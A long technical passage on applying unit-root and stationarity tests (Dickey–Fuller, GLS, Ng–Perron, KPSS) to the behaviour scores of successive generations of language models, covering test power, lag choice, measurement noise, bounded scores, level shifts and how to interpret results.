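For 20 generations with ρ = 0.9, c is 2 with one reading per generation and 2.10 with ten. It stays below 2.11 however many checkpoints the evaluator scores within those generations. Adding 20 more generations, with one reading each, would raise c to 4.

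The increase is larger if reversion is fast. With a half-life of one generation, ten checkpoints per generation raise c from 10 to 13.4 over the same 20 generations. By the long-series figures, this would raise the power of the ordinary test from about 31 per cent to 50 per cent. The real gain is smaller because these figures understate the power of the original 20 readings. The calculation also assumes that the score follows one rule throughout, which is unlikely for checkpoints within a round.

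The reverse of this argument can save some work. Suppose a lineage runs for 200 generations and the half-life is 20. Scoring every generation gives a c of 6.8, and scoring every fifth one gives 6.4. An evaluator with slow reversion to look for could skip four evaluations in five and lose little power, as long as the developers still trained all 200 generations. (She would lose more if the evaluations themselves were noisy, because extra readings help to average that noise out.)

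### What added lags cost

In *Relative Power of t Type Tests for Stationary and Unit Root Processes*, Gonzalo and Lee (1996) simulated series of 100 readings with ρ = 0.9 and independent disturbances, so the test needed no added lags. With a constant in the regression, its power was 31 per cent without lags, 30 per cent with one and 24 per cent with four.

The loss can be greater when ρ is further from 1. Elliott and colleagues also simulated series of 100 readings, using a standard criterion to select from three to eight lags for each. With ρ = 0.8 and independent disturbances, the ordinary test rejected a unit root 59 per cent of the time, compared with a theoretical 85 per cent in long series.

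Paparoditis and Politis used R's *tseries* package to test 130 yearly readings of global temperature for a unit root around a linear trend. To set the number of lags, the package by default subtracts one from the length of the series, takes the cube root and rounds down. This gave five lags and a P value of 0.70. With one lag, the P value was just under 0.01.

Paparoditis and Politis attribute the difference to the power lost by adding lags, but the example doesn't clearly show this. With 130 readings, five lags and a trend, their formula for the typical t-ratio, −√(n/p), implies a power of about 95 per cent, so a P value of 0.70 would be very surprising in a reverting series. The formula may be too optimistic, since it doesn't contain ρ and so cannot be right when ρ is close to 1. One lag may also have been too few. The data showed some dependence at a lag of four years, which they treated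 as negligible to keep the model simple. If that dependence was real, the low P value could be misleading.

For eleven readings, the same default gives two lags. If the regression includes a constant and a trend, eight pairs remain to estimate five coefficients. An analyst who doesn't check the command's settings could therefore be testing for reversion with three degrees of freedom.

Some tests don't require a choice of lags. Nielsen's test divides the variance of the series by the variance of a partly accumulated version, in which each value is a weighted sum of all the scores up to that point. In a long series, correlation between neighbouring disturbances changes both variances by the same proportion, so it cancels out. In theory, the version that estimates the level by GLS needs 34 per cent more readings than the GLS Dickey–Fuller test to reach 50 per cent power when the model has only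 a constant, and 12 per cent more when it also has a trend.

That comparison assumes the analyst knows the right number of lags. When Nielsen simulated series of 100 readings and used a criterion to choose the lags, the new test was usually about 20 per cent more powerful than the GLS test for ρ below 0.9. However, it had a higher rate of false rejections when successive disturbances tended to cancel each other. Nielsen did not simulate any series shorter than 100 readings, so it is hard to say how the test would perform with 20.

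### The starting score

The power of the GLS test depends heavily on where the series starts, because the test's estimate of the level gives so much weight to the first score. Elliott and colleagues simulated this with series of 100 readings. In one set, each series started one disturbance away from its long-run level. In the other, the starting score was a random draw from the long-run distribution, as if the lineage had already been running for a long time. The table shows how often each test rejected a unit root when the disturbances were independent and the criterion chose at least three lags.

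| ρ | Ordinary test, start at the level | Ordinary test, random start | GLS test, start at the level | GLS test, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 11% | 28% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 24% | 60% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 60% | 93% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 84% | 99% | 80% |

The random start hardly affects the ordinary test, but it removes much of the GLS test's advantage, and at ρ = 0.7 the ordinary test is slightly better. The "best test" column in the table of run lengths therefore shows the best case, in which a lineage starts close to its long-run level, and an evaluator seldom knows in advance whether hers does.

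In 2003, Ulrich Müller and Graham Elliott worked out the highest possible power under different assumptions about how widely starting scores vary. Haldrup and Jansson report that Müller and Elliott found the GLS test's power to be well below this maximum once the spread of starting scores is moderately large. The ordinary Dickey–Fuller test behaves much like the test that is best when the spread is rather large, so it is a reasonable choice for a lineage that starts from an extreme.

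#### Starting far from the level

Starting far from the long-run level can raise the power of the ordinary test, because the expected move back is proportional to the deviation. Take a refusal rate with process noise of 2 points and ρ = 0.7, followed for 20 generations. If it starts at its long-run level, the typical t-ratio is about −2, and the test will usually fail to reject a unit root. If it starts 20 points above that level, the expected fall is 6 points in the first generation and only about 1 point in the sixth. This pattern moves the typical t-ratio to about −4, past the critical value of −3.02.

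The same start helps much less if ρ is 0.9. The expected fall is 2 points in the first generation and still 0.3 points in the twentieth, a difference smaller than one generation's noise, and the typical t-ratio is only about −1.7. Most of the series is a gradual decline, which a random walk with a downward trend could also produce. A distant start therefore helps only if the run is long enough for the score to return most of the way to its mean and level off.

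### Do unit-root tests deserve their reputation?

Gonzalo and Lee object that econometricians single out unit-root tests for a weakness that ordinary tests share. They accept that the power is low, but to see whether it is unusually low, they used the same regression to test other values of ρ. For example, they simulated series with ρ = 0.4 and tested the null hypothesis that ρ was 0.5.

Each series had 100 readings. The table shows the power of tests at the 5 per cent level for two pairs of values that are equally far apart.

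| Regression | Null ρ = 1, true ρ = 0.9 | Null ρ = 0.5, true ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, no lags | 31% | 26% |
| Constant, one unnecessary lag | 30% | 13% |
| Constant, four unnecessary lags | 24% | 6% |
| Constant and trend, no lags | 18% | 25% |
| Constant and trend, one unnecessary lag | 18% | 13% |

The unit-root test has less power than an ordinary t-test only if the regression includes a trend and no lags. Analysts rarely know the right number of lags, so Gonzalo and Lee conclude that the Dickey–Fuller tests do not have less power in general.

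The comparison is fair to the test and, if anything, understates how much information 100 readings contain about a unit root. The standard error of an estimate of ρ is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/T), which is 0.087 at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.044 at ρ = 0.9. Distinguishing 1.0 from 0.9 should therefore be easier than detecting an equal gap near 0.5. The best unit-root test does have 76 per cent power at this distance if the series starts near its level. The ordinary test loses most of that advantage because of how it estimates the mean.

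Model lineages are short, and shortening a series hurts a unit-root test more than a test of a value such as ρ = 0.5. The smallest difference in ρ that a test can detect is proportional to 1/T near a unit root, but to 1/√T near 0.5. With 20 readings, a rough calculation gives the test of 0.5 against 0.4 a power of about 12 per cent. The ordinary unit-root test has less power to detect an equal difference, between 1 and 0.9. It reaches 12 per cent only at c = 5, and here c = T(1 − ρ) = 2.

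The objection does not change the run lengths in the table above either. If the half-life is ten generations, the ordinary test needs about 200 generations for an even chance of detecting reversion, whether or not other tests are equally weak. Confusing a ρ of 1.0 with 0.9 also matters more in practice than confusing 0.5 with 0.4. The half-life is one generation at 0.5 and about three quarters of a generation at 0.4, so an evaluator would lose little by confusing them. At 1.0 a shock never fades, while at 0.9 half of it is gone in seven generations. Gonzalo and Lee concede a similar point for economics.

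## Measurement noise, bounded scores and changed conditions

Low power makes an analyst miss reversion that exists. Noisy readings can cause the opposite error by making a wandering score look as if it returns to a level. The Dickey–Fuller test then rejects a true unit root far more often than the nominal 5 per cent.

### Why a noisy random walk seems to revert

Suppose the true score x(t) is a random walk whose steps have variance q. The evaluator records y(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is measurement noise with variance r, independent from one reading to the next. Each recorded change is then

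Δy(t) = ε(t) + e(t) − e(t−1)

and has variance q + 2r. The next change contains −e(t), so a reading that is too high by chance raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount. Successive changes therefore have a covariance of −r and a correlation of

−r/(q + 2r)

Without measurement noise the correlation is zero. If the true score never moves at all, it is −0.5.

If a model refuses 80 per cent of requests and each reading uses 200 independent answers, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, and its square, r, is 0.0008. If the true rate moves in steps with a standard deviation of 0.01, the step variance q is 0.0001 and the correlation is −0.47. On a plot, this random walk would look much like noise around a constant.

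Measurement error badly affects the Dickey–Fuller regression because the same error, e(t−1), raises the previous score and lowers the change that follows. A rough calculation for 20 pairs gives a typical slope of −0.77, which implies a ρ of 0.23 and a half-life of half a generation, even though the score has no half-life. With 20 pairs, the test rejects a unit root when the estimated ρ is below about 0.33, so it would reject more often than not.

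Adding more generations does not help. Under Haldrup and Jansson's formula for long series, the typical t-ratio in this example settles between −5 and −6, well past the critical value of −2.86.

The same noise shortens the apparent half-life of a score that does revert. With ρ = 0.9 and the same q and r, the regression on a long series gives an estimated ρ of about 0.36, which implies a half-life of 0.7 generations when the true value is 6.6.

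### How often the tests go wrong

The best-known simulations of this problem are those of Schwert (1988), in *Tests For Unit Roots*, which appeared in a journal in 1989. They used unit-root series in which part of each disturbance cancels in the next period:

Δy(t) = η(t) − 0.8η(t−1), where the η are independent

A random walk measured with normal noise behaves this way. The coefficient is 0.8 when r = 20q, 0.5 when r = 2q, and about 0.70 in the refusal example, where r = 8q.

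*Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests* (Ng and Perron, 2001) cites Schwert for false-rejection rates as high as 100 per cent when the coefficient is 0.8. *Testing Economic Time Series for Stationarity and Nonstationarity* (Shin, 1992) summarises Schwert's results and those of several later studies. At the same coefficient, the uncorrected Dickey–Fuller test rejected a true unit root almost every time, even with 500 or 1,000 readings.

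In a 1994 survey, Stock ran similar simulations with 100 readings and a constant in the regression. The table shows how often tests with a nominal size of 5 per cent rejected a true unit root. The Phillips–Perron test uses the basic regression, then corrects the result for correlation between disturbances.

| Test | No measurement noise | r = 2q | r = 20q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickey–Fuller, four lags | 5% | 6% | 30% |
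| Dickey–Fuller, lags chosen by the Bayesian criterion | 6% | 8% | 46% |
| GLS Dickey–Fuller, lags chosen by the Bayesian criterion | 7% | 11% | 45% |
| Phillips–Perron | 6% | 44% | 98% |

Schwert also found the Phillips–Perron tests more sensitive than the Dickey–Fuller tests to a wrong model of the disturbances.

Adding enough lags to the test reduces false rejections. For the GLS test with 100 readings and r = 20q, Ng and Perron found false-rejection rates of 99 per cent with no lags, 62 per cent with two, 32 per cent with four and 10 per cent with ten. The rates were almost the same with 250 readings. A test on a lineage of 20 generations cannot include ten lags, because only ten pairs would remain to estimate at least eleven coefficients.

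Using so many lags can greatly reduce the test's power. Shin cites simulations by Stephen Blough in which a test with 12 lags and 100 readings rejected a unit root only 20 per cent of the time when the series was pure independent noise.

Blough gave a general argument for why this happens. For any stationary series of a given length, some unit-root process, such as a random walk with tiny steps and heavy measurement noise, produces almost identical data. A test that kept its size at 5 per cent for every such process could not reject a unit root more than 5 per cent of the time for any stationary series. Every usable test therefore has to rule out some of these processes in advance. Economists have to do this by assumption, but evaluators of language models can often calculate or measure r.

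### Reducing the noise or modelling it

The evaluator can also reduce r by collecting more answers. In the refusal example, 1,600 answers per generation bring r down to the size of q, and the correlation is then −0.33. With 16,000 answers, the correlation is −0.08. Collecting more answers takes computing time, especially if a second model has to judge them, but it requires no further training.

Using the same prompts at every generation removes another source of noise. Suppose an evaluator asks 20 prompts ten times each, and the model always refuses half of them and refuses each of the others 60 per cent of the time. If she keeps the same prompts, r is 0.0006. If she draws 20 new prompts each time from a large pool of these two kinds, the mix also varies and r is 0.0026. However, a result from fixed prompts applies only to those prompts. If they enter the training data, the score may also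 move for reasons unrelated to the general behaviour.

A *state-space model* represents both kinds of noise. One equation describes the hidden true score, using the autoregression from earlier, and a second describes the reading as y(t) = x(t) + e(t). The analyst fixes r at its known value and estimates ρ, μ and q by maximum likelihood. At each generation, the Kalman filter predicts the hidden score and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading, going further when the reading is less noisy. The analyst still needs simulated critical values to test ρ = 1.

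Even when r is known, measurement noise can make q hard to estimate. In the refusal example, the recorded changes have a variance of 0.0017, of which measurement noise contributes 0.0016. Subtracting the second figure from the first should give q, but a variance estimated from 20 changes has a standard error of about 0.00065, more than six times q. The likelihood uses the data more efficiently, but a constant score and a slow random walk may still fit a series of this length about equally well.

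r also has to be accurate. The formula p(1 − p)/n assumes independent answers and a judge that always gives the same verdict. If the sampling software gives every request in a batch identical random draws, as it did in the StableLM runs described earlier, 200 answers contain less information than the formula assumes. An r that is too small leaves some false reversion, while one that is too large dismisses real movement as noise. The evaluator can check r by scoring the same model several times with different seeds.

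Another remedy, which needs no value for r, is to use the score from two generations back as a stand-in for the previous score in the regression. The older score carries information about the previous true score but does not share the previous score's reading error. Alastair Hall proposed tests of this kind in 1989 and, according to Shin, found them much better than the uncorrected test when only neighbouring disturbances are correlated. When reversion is fast, however, the older score carries little information about the previous one, and the estimate becomes very imprecise. Shin concluded that no procedure then available worked well in finite samples when disturbances had strong negative correlation.

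#### The Ng–Perron tests

Serena Ng and Pierre Perron developed a group of tests, called M tests, that are much less sensitive to this kind of correlation. Over many generations the measurement errors in successive changes cancel, so the total change has a variance of about q per generation, which econometricians call the *long-run variance* of the changes. One of the M tests compares the spread of the scores with the spread expected from a random walk with that long-run variance, and rejects a unit root if the scores stayed too close together.

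Haldrup and Jansson report a false-rejection rate of about 6 per cent for an M test at a coefficient of 0.8. They add that the M tests are also robust to occasional outliers, which have a similar effect to measurement noise because a single high reading produces a jump up and then a jump down.

This performance depends on estimating the long-run variance well, which again takes many lags. With 100 readings and r = 20q, Ng and Perron's M test falsely rejected 54 per cent of the time with two lags and 8 per cent with ten. But when the disturbances were independent, using ten lags raised its false-rejection rate from 6.5 to 18.5 per cent.

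In one setting with 250 readings, a trend and r = 20q, the best number of lags was ten. Ng and Perron's modified version of Akaike's criterion typically gave eight, but more than half the time the Bayesian criterion gave three. Using eight lags would leave a 20-generation lineage with two or three degrees of freedom, so for short runs, collecting more answers per generation is a better remedy than improving the test.

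### A selection loop with three sources of noise

Few training experiments separate process noise from measurement noise. One researcher did so in a five-week project in 2026, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each training round that followed, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model then trained on those.

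Between rounds, separate prompts measured the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, the untrained base model scored the answers to three fixed questions about the model's own coding habits.

The researcher borrowed the forecasting method from population genetics. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the scores among the candidates for a prompt, and *agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Their product predicts how far the average score of the kept answers will differ from the average of all six candidates. Over 367 rounds, it explained 80 per cent of the variance in this difference. The method then forecasts that the next model's score will equal the average score of the answers it trained on. Over 340 rounds, this rule had an average error of 0.081, compared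 with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

Forecasts of a whole run used only the spread, agreement and mix of candidates from the first round. They missed the final score by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

To simulate full trajectories, the researcher added noise at three points and set the size of each from the errors observed there:

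- An evaluator reads the score from a limited number of answers.
- The judge's choices do not exactly match the product of spread and agreement.
- Training brings the model close to the average of the kept answers, but not exactly to it.

Only the noise in reading the score is measurement noise. The other two sources are process noise.

The simulated runs resembled the real ones. Their final scores had a standard deviation of 0.387, against 0.370 in the real runs, and they changed direction 1.22 times per run, against 1.20. Total movement from round to round was 0.709, against 0.648. The bands meant to contain 80 per cent of the final scores contained 89 per cent, so they were a little too wide. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the noise sizes came from errors measured in the same kind of loop.

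Forecast error came mainly from changes in agreement, which drifted as training changed the candidates given to the judge. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this drift raised some scores and lowered others, so a single run from that set would have been a poor guide to how the behaviour tends to change.

Most of the movement came in the early rounds, after which the runs levelled off. A score can level off without being near an attractor. In one run, the score was stuck because the candidates had become too similar for the judge's preferences to matter. When the researcher added answers from the base model, the candidates varied again and the score moved. In another run, the score had climbed almost to the top of the scale, then reversed when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the less risky answer. The researcher tested each intervention in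 a single experiment.

The project shows that an experimenter can measure each source of noise directly instead of inferring it from one series of scores. But it covered only two model families and two behaviours, and its runs were far too short for a unit-root test.

### Scores confined between 0 and 1

A refusal rate must stay between 0 and 1. A random walk that reaches 1 can only stay there or come down, and this return looks like mean reversion. Cavaliere and Xu (2014), in *Testing for unit roots in bounded time series*, point out that standard tests tend to reject a true unit root too often when a series has bounds, even in very long samples.

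The bounds matter when the score could plausibly reach them during the run. With steps of 0.02, a random walk typically moves about 0.09 in 20 generations. A walk that starts at 0.5 will almost certainly stay clear of both ends, so the ordinary critical values are still reasonable, but one that starts at 0.95 has roughly an even chance of reaching 1.

Giuseppe Cavaliere proposed corrected Phillips–Perron tests for bounded series in 2005. Cavaliere and Xu later developed versions of the augmented Dickey–Fuller and M tests that did better in simulations. Their tests keep the statistics in much the same form but take the critical values from simulated random walks with the same bounds as the series. The R package *boundedur* (Alkhalaf, 2026) implements these tests for series with a lower bound or with both lower and upper bounds.

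The corrected critical values are more negative, so the analyst loses some power. They also rest on theory for long series, so with ten or twenty generations she would do better to simulate bounded random walks of that exact length, starting from the observed first score. She also has to decide whether a walk that reaches 1 bounces off or sticks there, because the critical values differ and training could plausibly produce either behaviour.

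#### Ceilings that imitate attractors

A metric can also stop changing while the behaviour continues to change. Suppose a judge scores flattery from 1 to 100 and gives 100 to anything effusive. If flattery increases steadily in every lineage, lineages that start at 40, 60 and 80 will all end at 100, as they would if 100 were an attractor. However, they stay at 100 because the judge cannot give a higher score, not because anything pulls them back to it.

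A floor can have the same effect. In the biography experiment described earlier, the model's general-knowledge score fell to chance level, and it would probably have stayed there even if the model had got much worse.

If an attractor is in the middle of the scale, an experimenter can start lineages on both sides of it and watch them converge. At a ceiling, lineages can start only below, so a better check is to use harder questions or a judge with a wider scale, so that the same models score somewhere in the middle.

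#### What a logit scale can do

Analysts often convert a rate p to its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. A rate of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.98 becomes 3.89. A random walk in the logit never hits a bound, and equal steps in the logit change the rate less and less as it nears 0 or 1.

The logit conversion makes readings near the ends much noisier. With 200 answers, the standard error of the logit is about 0.18 at a rate of 0.8 and 0.51 at 0.98. If the model refuses all 200 requests, the logit is infinite, and the analyst has to add an arbitrary fraction of an answer to both the refusal and non-refusal counts to get a finite value. Choosing a scale also means making an assumption about the process, because a score that follows a random walk on one scale does not follow one on the other. A short lineage will seldom provide enough data to tell which scale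 is right. The conversion also cannot recover differences that a saturated judge never recorded.

A state-space model can handle the first two problems by applying the logit to the hidden rate and modelling refusals as counts. *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (Wu, Wang and Huang, 2026) takes this approach with repeated assessments of patients with Parkinson's disease, using a logit to link categorical answers to several hidden traits that follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process around a trend.

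They warn that the scale of a hidden process and its persistence over time can be confounded with the parameters of the measurement. To prevent this, they fix the long-run variance of each trait and tie certain questions to a single trait. Their simulations used 600 subjects per data set, and their guarantees apply as the number of subjects grows, even if each has only a few visits. A single lineage corresponds to one subject, so it provides very little data for fitting such a model.

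### Level shifts that hide reversion

Changes in the conditions of measurement or training usually cause the opposite error. Suppose a refusal rate reverts quickly to its mean, with ρ = 0.3 and a long-run standard deviation of 3 points. Halfway through a run of 20 generations, the evaluator switches to a stricter judge, which lowers every later score by 15 points. Nearly all the early scores are then above the overall average and nearly all the later ones below it, so deviations from the average seem to persist.

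By a rough calculation, the fitted ρ is about 0.8. With 20 pairs, the test rejects a unit root only if the fitted ρ is below 0.33, so it does not reject here. Without the change of judge, it usually would have.

Pierre Perron argued in 1989 that a single large break in economic data, such as the crash of 1929, could make a series that reverts to a trend look like one with a unit root. His test adds terms for the break to the regression, uses critical values that allow for them, and assumes that the date of the break is known in advance. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected that economists often choose the date by looking at the data. Their 1992 test computes a t-ratio for every possible date and uses the most negative one. This requires a stricter critical value, because a search over many dates will often find one that makes a random walk seem to revert.

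Evaluators are in a better position than economists because they know when they changed the judge or the prompts. If they kept the old answers, they can rescore them all with the new judge and remove the break without estimating it. If they changed the prompts, they have to run the old models again, which is a good reason to save the weights from every generation.

Rescoring cannot undo a change in the training recipe, because the behaviour itself now follows a different rule. The analyst can give the later generations their own constant, as Perron did, but this assumes that ρ stayed the same. If ρ also changed, she has to test two shorter series separately. Companies change the recipe with almost every release, so a separate constant for each change would soon leave too little data to test ρ.

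### Shrinking process noise

The Dickey–Fuller critical values assume that process noise has the same variance throughout the run, but in some training loops the variance shrinks. Suppose a refusal rate starts at 60 per cent, moves to 70 by chance in the first generation and never moves again. The first change is +10 from a score of 60, and every later change is 0 from a score of 70. If each change is plotted against the score before it, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of −1, which looks like perfect reversion to 70. The rate could just as easily have fallen by 10 points in the first generation, and the fitted level would then have been 50.

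Less extreme versions could arise when developers add each batch of model-written data to a growing pool. In the toy loop with equal batches, a fixed variance and no fresh data, the mean of the pool still has a ρ of exactly 1. But the first batch added makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so the steps shrink in the same proportions. These three additions account for about two thirds of the variance the mean will ever accumulate. The mean therefore moves mostly at the start and then levels off, like a score approaching an attractor. The loop described earlier, which freezes at a random place, eventually shows the same pattern.

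Stock's survey found that uneven noise distorts unit-root tests much less than correlation between disturbances does. That finding concerns noise whose variance fluctuates, but a variance that falls steadily towards zero is a harder case. *Bootstrap-Assisted Unit Root Testing With Piecewise Locally Stationary Errors* cites a series of tests, several by Cavaliere and Robert Taylor, that allow for both gradual and sudden changes in variance.

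One such method, the *wild bootstrap*, is simple enough to use on a short lineage. The analyst keeps the size and order of the observed changes but gives each a random sign. She adds them up to produce artificial random walks whose large and small steps fall in the same places as in the real series, then compares the real t-ratio with those of the artificial walks. Ten changes have only 1,024 possible sign patterns, so she can try them all. The method requires changes that are independent and equally likely to go up or down, so it cannot be used on a series with a trend or substantial measurement noise.

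A more direct check, as with the loop that freezes, is to compare the levels at which separate lineages flatten out.

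## What a rejection or a non-rejection allows one to conclude

Longer series raise a test's power, and careful measurement prevents many false rejections. But even with perfect measurements, no test can separate every series that has a unit root from every series that does not. Several econometricians explained why around 1990, and their argument limits what an evaluator can conclude from a rejection or a non-rejection.

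### Every reverting series has a near-twin with a unit root

The argument, which came up earlier in connection with noisy measurements, has three premises:

1. A stationary series plus a random walk has a unit root, however small the random walk's steps are.
2. In a series of fixed length, small enough steps leave the data almost unchanged, so any test rejects the series with and without the random walk about equally often.
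3. A test with a true size of 5 per cent rejects no unit-root series more than 5 per cent of the time.

*The Relationship between Power and Level for Generic Unit Root Tests* (Blough, 1992) shows that a generic unit-root test's power against any stationary series can be no higher than its true size.

Suppose the refusal rate has ρ = 0.8 and process noise of 2 points, so its long-run standard deviation is 3.3 points. A second series is the same refusal rate plus an independent random walk with steps of 0.05 points. After 20 generations the random walk has typically moved 0.2 points, and the rejection rates of any test on 20 readings differ by at most one percentage point between the two series. After 10,000 generations the random walk has typically moved 5 points, and that typical distance keeps growing without limit.

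A stationary series can also look just like a random walk over 20 generations. With ρ = 0.9999, for example, the half-life is about 6,900 generations.

Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, uses the fact that any series with a unit root splits into a stationary part and a random walk. A unit-root test is therefore a test of whether the variance of that random walk is exactly zero. The answer depends only on whether shocks have a permanent effect, which cannot be observed in a finite series.

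Any test has low power against alternatives close to its null hypothesis, and for a test of whether a coin is fair, those are only the coins that are nearly fair. The problem is worse for unit-root tests because, as *Near Observational Equivalence and Persistence in GNP* (Blough, 1994) explains, every stationary series is close to some series with a unit root. This is true even of a series that reverts within a single generation.

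More data do not remove the problem. A test that almost always detects reversion in long series must also wrongly reject a unit root in series that have one but look mean-reverting at that length. Faust (1996), in *Near Observational Equivalence and Theoretical Size Problems with Unit Root Tests*, shows that the size of standard tests, meaning their highest false-rejection rate across the processes allowed, then rises towards 100 per cent if the analyst allows processes as general as those the tests were designed for. This is consistent with Paparoditis and Politis's proof that the augmented Dickey–Fuller test works for a wide range of disturbances. The false-rejection rate for any one process eventually settles at 5 per cent, but however long the analyst's series is, some other process needs a longer one.

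Blough simulated series of 186 quarterly readings, based on American output per head. The series responded to a shock in the same way for the first two quarters but differed in how much of it they kept permanently. When the shock faded completely, so that there was no unit root, the augmented test rejected a unit root 10.7 per cent of the time. When a shock of 1 had a permanent effect of 1, the test rejected 17.9 per cent of the time, so a rejection was more likely with this unit root than without one.

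### Narrowing the question

Cochrane agrees that the only solution is to restrict the processes under consideration. An analyst can test a pure random walk against a stationary series if she rules out all the processes in between. The original Dickey–Fuller test, for example, assumes that a known number of past scores is enough to predict the next one.

Someone who runs a training loop may have a reason beyond convenience to impose such a restriction. If every generation restarts from the same base model and trains on a fixed share of fresh human text, there is reason to expect all disturbances to fade. The restriction is harder to justify when each generation continues from the previous one's weights, because a small part of each change could stay in the weights permanently while the rest disappears.

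According to Blough, John Campbell and Pierre Perron argued in 1991 that failing to distinguish a unit-root process from a stationary one it closely resembles does little harm, because the two respond to shocks in nearly the same way over any finite horizon. Blough objects that this leaves the purpose of the test undefined. If nearly stationary processes count as stationary, researchers must decide how much persistence is too much, and the answer may differ from one use to another.

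Stating a horizon supplies that definition. In the refusal example, the small random walk typically moves half a point in 100 generations, compared with ordinary fluctuations of 3.3 points, so an evaluator planning for the next 100 generations can ignore it. In 1990, Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum asked whether economists know if output has a unit root and whether they should care. Blough quotes their answer, "No, and maybe not," and goes further, arguing that even certain knowledge of a unit root would imply nothing about the effect of a shock at any finite horizon.

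Cochrane gives one exception, where it matters to the theory whether a series has an exact unit root. Under certain assumptions, the ratio of share prices to dividends has a unit root if and only if the market contains a bubble. But even in this case, we cannot tell from the data whether there is a bubble.

He also doubts a common technical reason for testing. Many statistical methods need different critical values when a series has a unit root, so analysts test for one first to decide which values to use. A series with ρ = 0.98 is stationary, but with only 20 generations, the critical values for a random walk are more accurate than those from the normal distribution. An analyst who correctly classified the series as stationary would therefore use the less accurate values.

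### Tests whose null hypothesis is stationarity

A Dickey–Fuller test rejects a unit root only when the evidence against it is strong, so an obvious addition is a test whose null hypothesis is stationarity. The best known is the KPSS test, which Denis Kwiatkowski, Peter Phillips, Peter Schmidt and Yongcheol Shin published in 1992 in *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity against the alternative of a unit root*.

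The analyst subtracts the average of the series from every score and keeps a running total S(t) of the deviations. If the score crosses its average often, positive and negative deviations cancel and the total stays small. If it wanders, long stretches on one side of the average make the total large. The statistic is

KPSS = Σ S(t)² / (T²ω²)

where ω² is an estimate of the long-run variance of the score, which allows for correlation between nearby readings. In a long series, the test rejects stationarity at the 5 per cent level if the statistic is above 0.463.

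A test whose null hypothesis is stationarity works badly when reversion is slow, because a slowly reverting score, like one with a unit root, spends long stretches on one side of its average. Caner and Kilian (2000), in *Size Distortions of Tests of the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity*, simulated stationary series and counted how often such a test wrongly rejected stationarity at a nominal 5 per cent level.

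| ρ | Half-life in periods | 100 readings | 300 readings | 600 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 51% | 69% | 76% |

Longer series hardly reduce false rejections of stationarity and sometimes increase them. An alternative test by Stephen Leybourne and Brendan McCabe did better in most of the longer series, but with 100 readings and ρ = 0.95 it wrongly rejected stationarity 55 per cent of the time.

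Simulated critical values can restore the correct size. For 100 quarterly readings and a half-life of five years, Caner and Kilian raise the KPSS threshold from 0.463 to 0.749, but the test then detects a unit root only about 20 per cent of the time. In *Size and power of tests of stationarity in highly autocorrelated time series*, Müller (2005) finds that this trade-off is general, with stationarity tests either rejecting too often even when reversion is strong or distinguishing poorly between reversion and a unit root. In a 2002 working paper on the same subject, Müller traces this behaviour to the way the tests estimate the long-run variance.

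In very short series, the KPSS test can miss even a steady trend. Caner and Kilian set the number of lags in the long-run variance ω² to 12(T/100)^¼, rounded down, which gives six lags for eleven readings and eight for twenty. With those settings, a score that rises by the same amount in every generation gives a KPSS statistic of 0.37 for eleven readings and 0.39 for twenty. Both are below the 5% critical value of 0.463, so the test would not reject a stable level.

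#### Using both tests

Analysts often run a Dickey–Fuller test and a KPSS test on the same series, hoping the results will confirm each other. The two tests together have four possible outcomes.

| Dickey–Fuller test | KPSS test | Usual interpretation | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | Mean reversion | A random walk with noisy measurements |
| Does not reject | Rejects | Unit root | Slow reversion |
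| Rejects | Rejects | Neither model fits | A false rejection by either test |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little information | Almost any process, if the run is short |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. With 100 readings and ρ = 0.95, the KPSS test wrongly rejects stationarity 30 per cent of the time, and the ordinary Dickey–Fuller test correctly rejects a unit root only about 12 per cent of the time. The two tests together will therefore appear to confirm a non-existent unit root in between 18 and 30 per cent of such series. Caner and Kilian conclude that using both tests favours the unit root whether or not it is there.

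Stationarity tests and unit-root tests also often contradict each other. Caner and Kilian tested quarterly real exchange rates for 20 countries. For 14 of them, the Leybourne–McCabe test rejected stationarity and the GLS version of the Dickey–Fuller test rejected a unit root at the 5 or 10 per cent level.

Short lineages usually fall in the last row. Liu's eleven perplexity readings gave a Dickey–Fuller t-ratio of −0.83, and a new calculation from the same readings gives a KPSS statistic of 0.36 with six lags, so neither test rejects at the 5 per cent level. With one lag the KPSS statistic is 0.59 and the test does reject, so the result depends on the choice of lags. However, using few lags also makes the KPSS test reject too often when reversion is slow.

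### Three ways to decide when power is low

An evaluator may have to act before a test can be conclusive. She can change the significance level, calculate how probable each hypothesis is, or replace the unit-root question with one closer to her decision.

#### Choose the significance level from the costs

The usual 5 per cent level treats a false rejection as the main danger, however rarely the test detects real reversion. Kim and Choi (2017), in *Unit Roots in Economic and Financial Time Series*, choose the level that minimises the expected loss instead:

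pαL₁ + (1 − p)βL₂

One can choose the significance level α to minimise the expected loss, pαL₁ + (1 − p)βL₂. Here p is the probability of a unit root before seeing the data, and β is the probability of missing real reversion. L₁ is the loss from wrongly rejecting a unit root, and L₂ is the loss from missing reversion. If the two hypotheses are equally likely and the two losses are equal, this amounts to minimising α + β.

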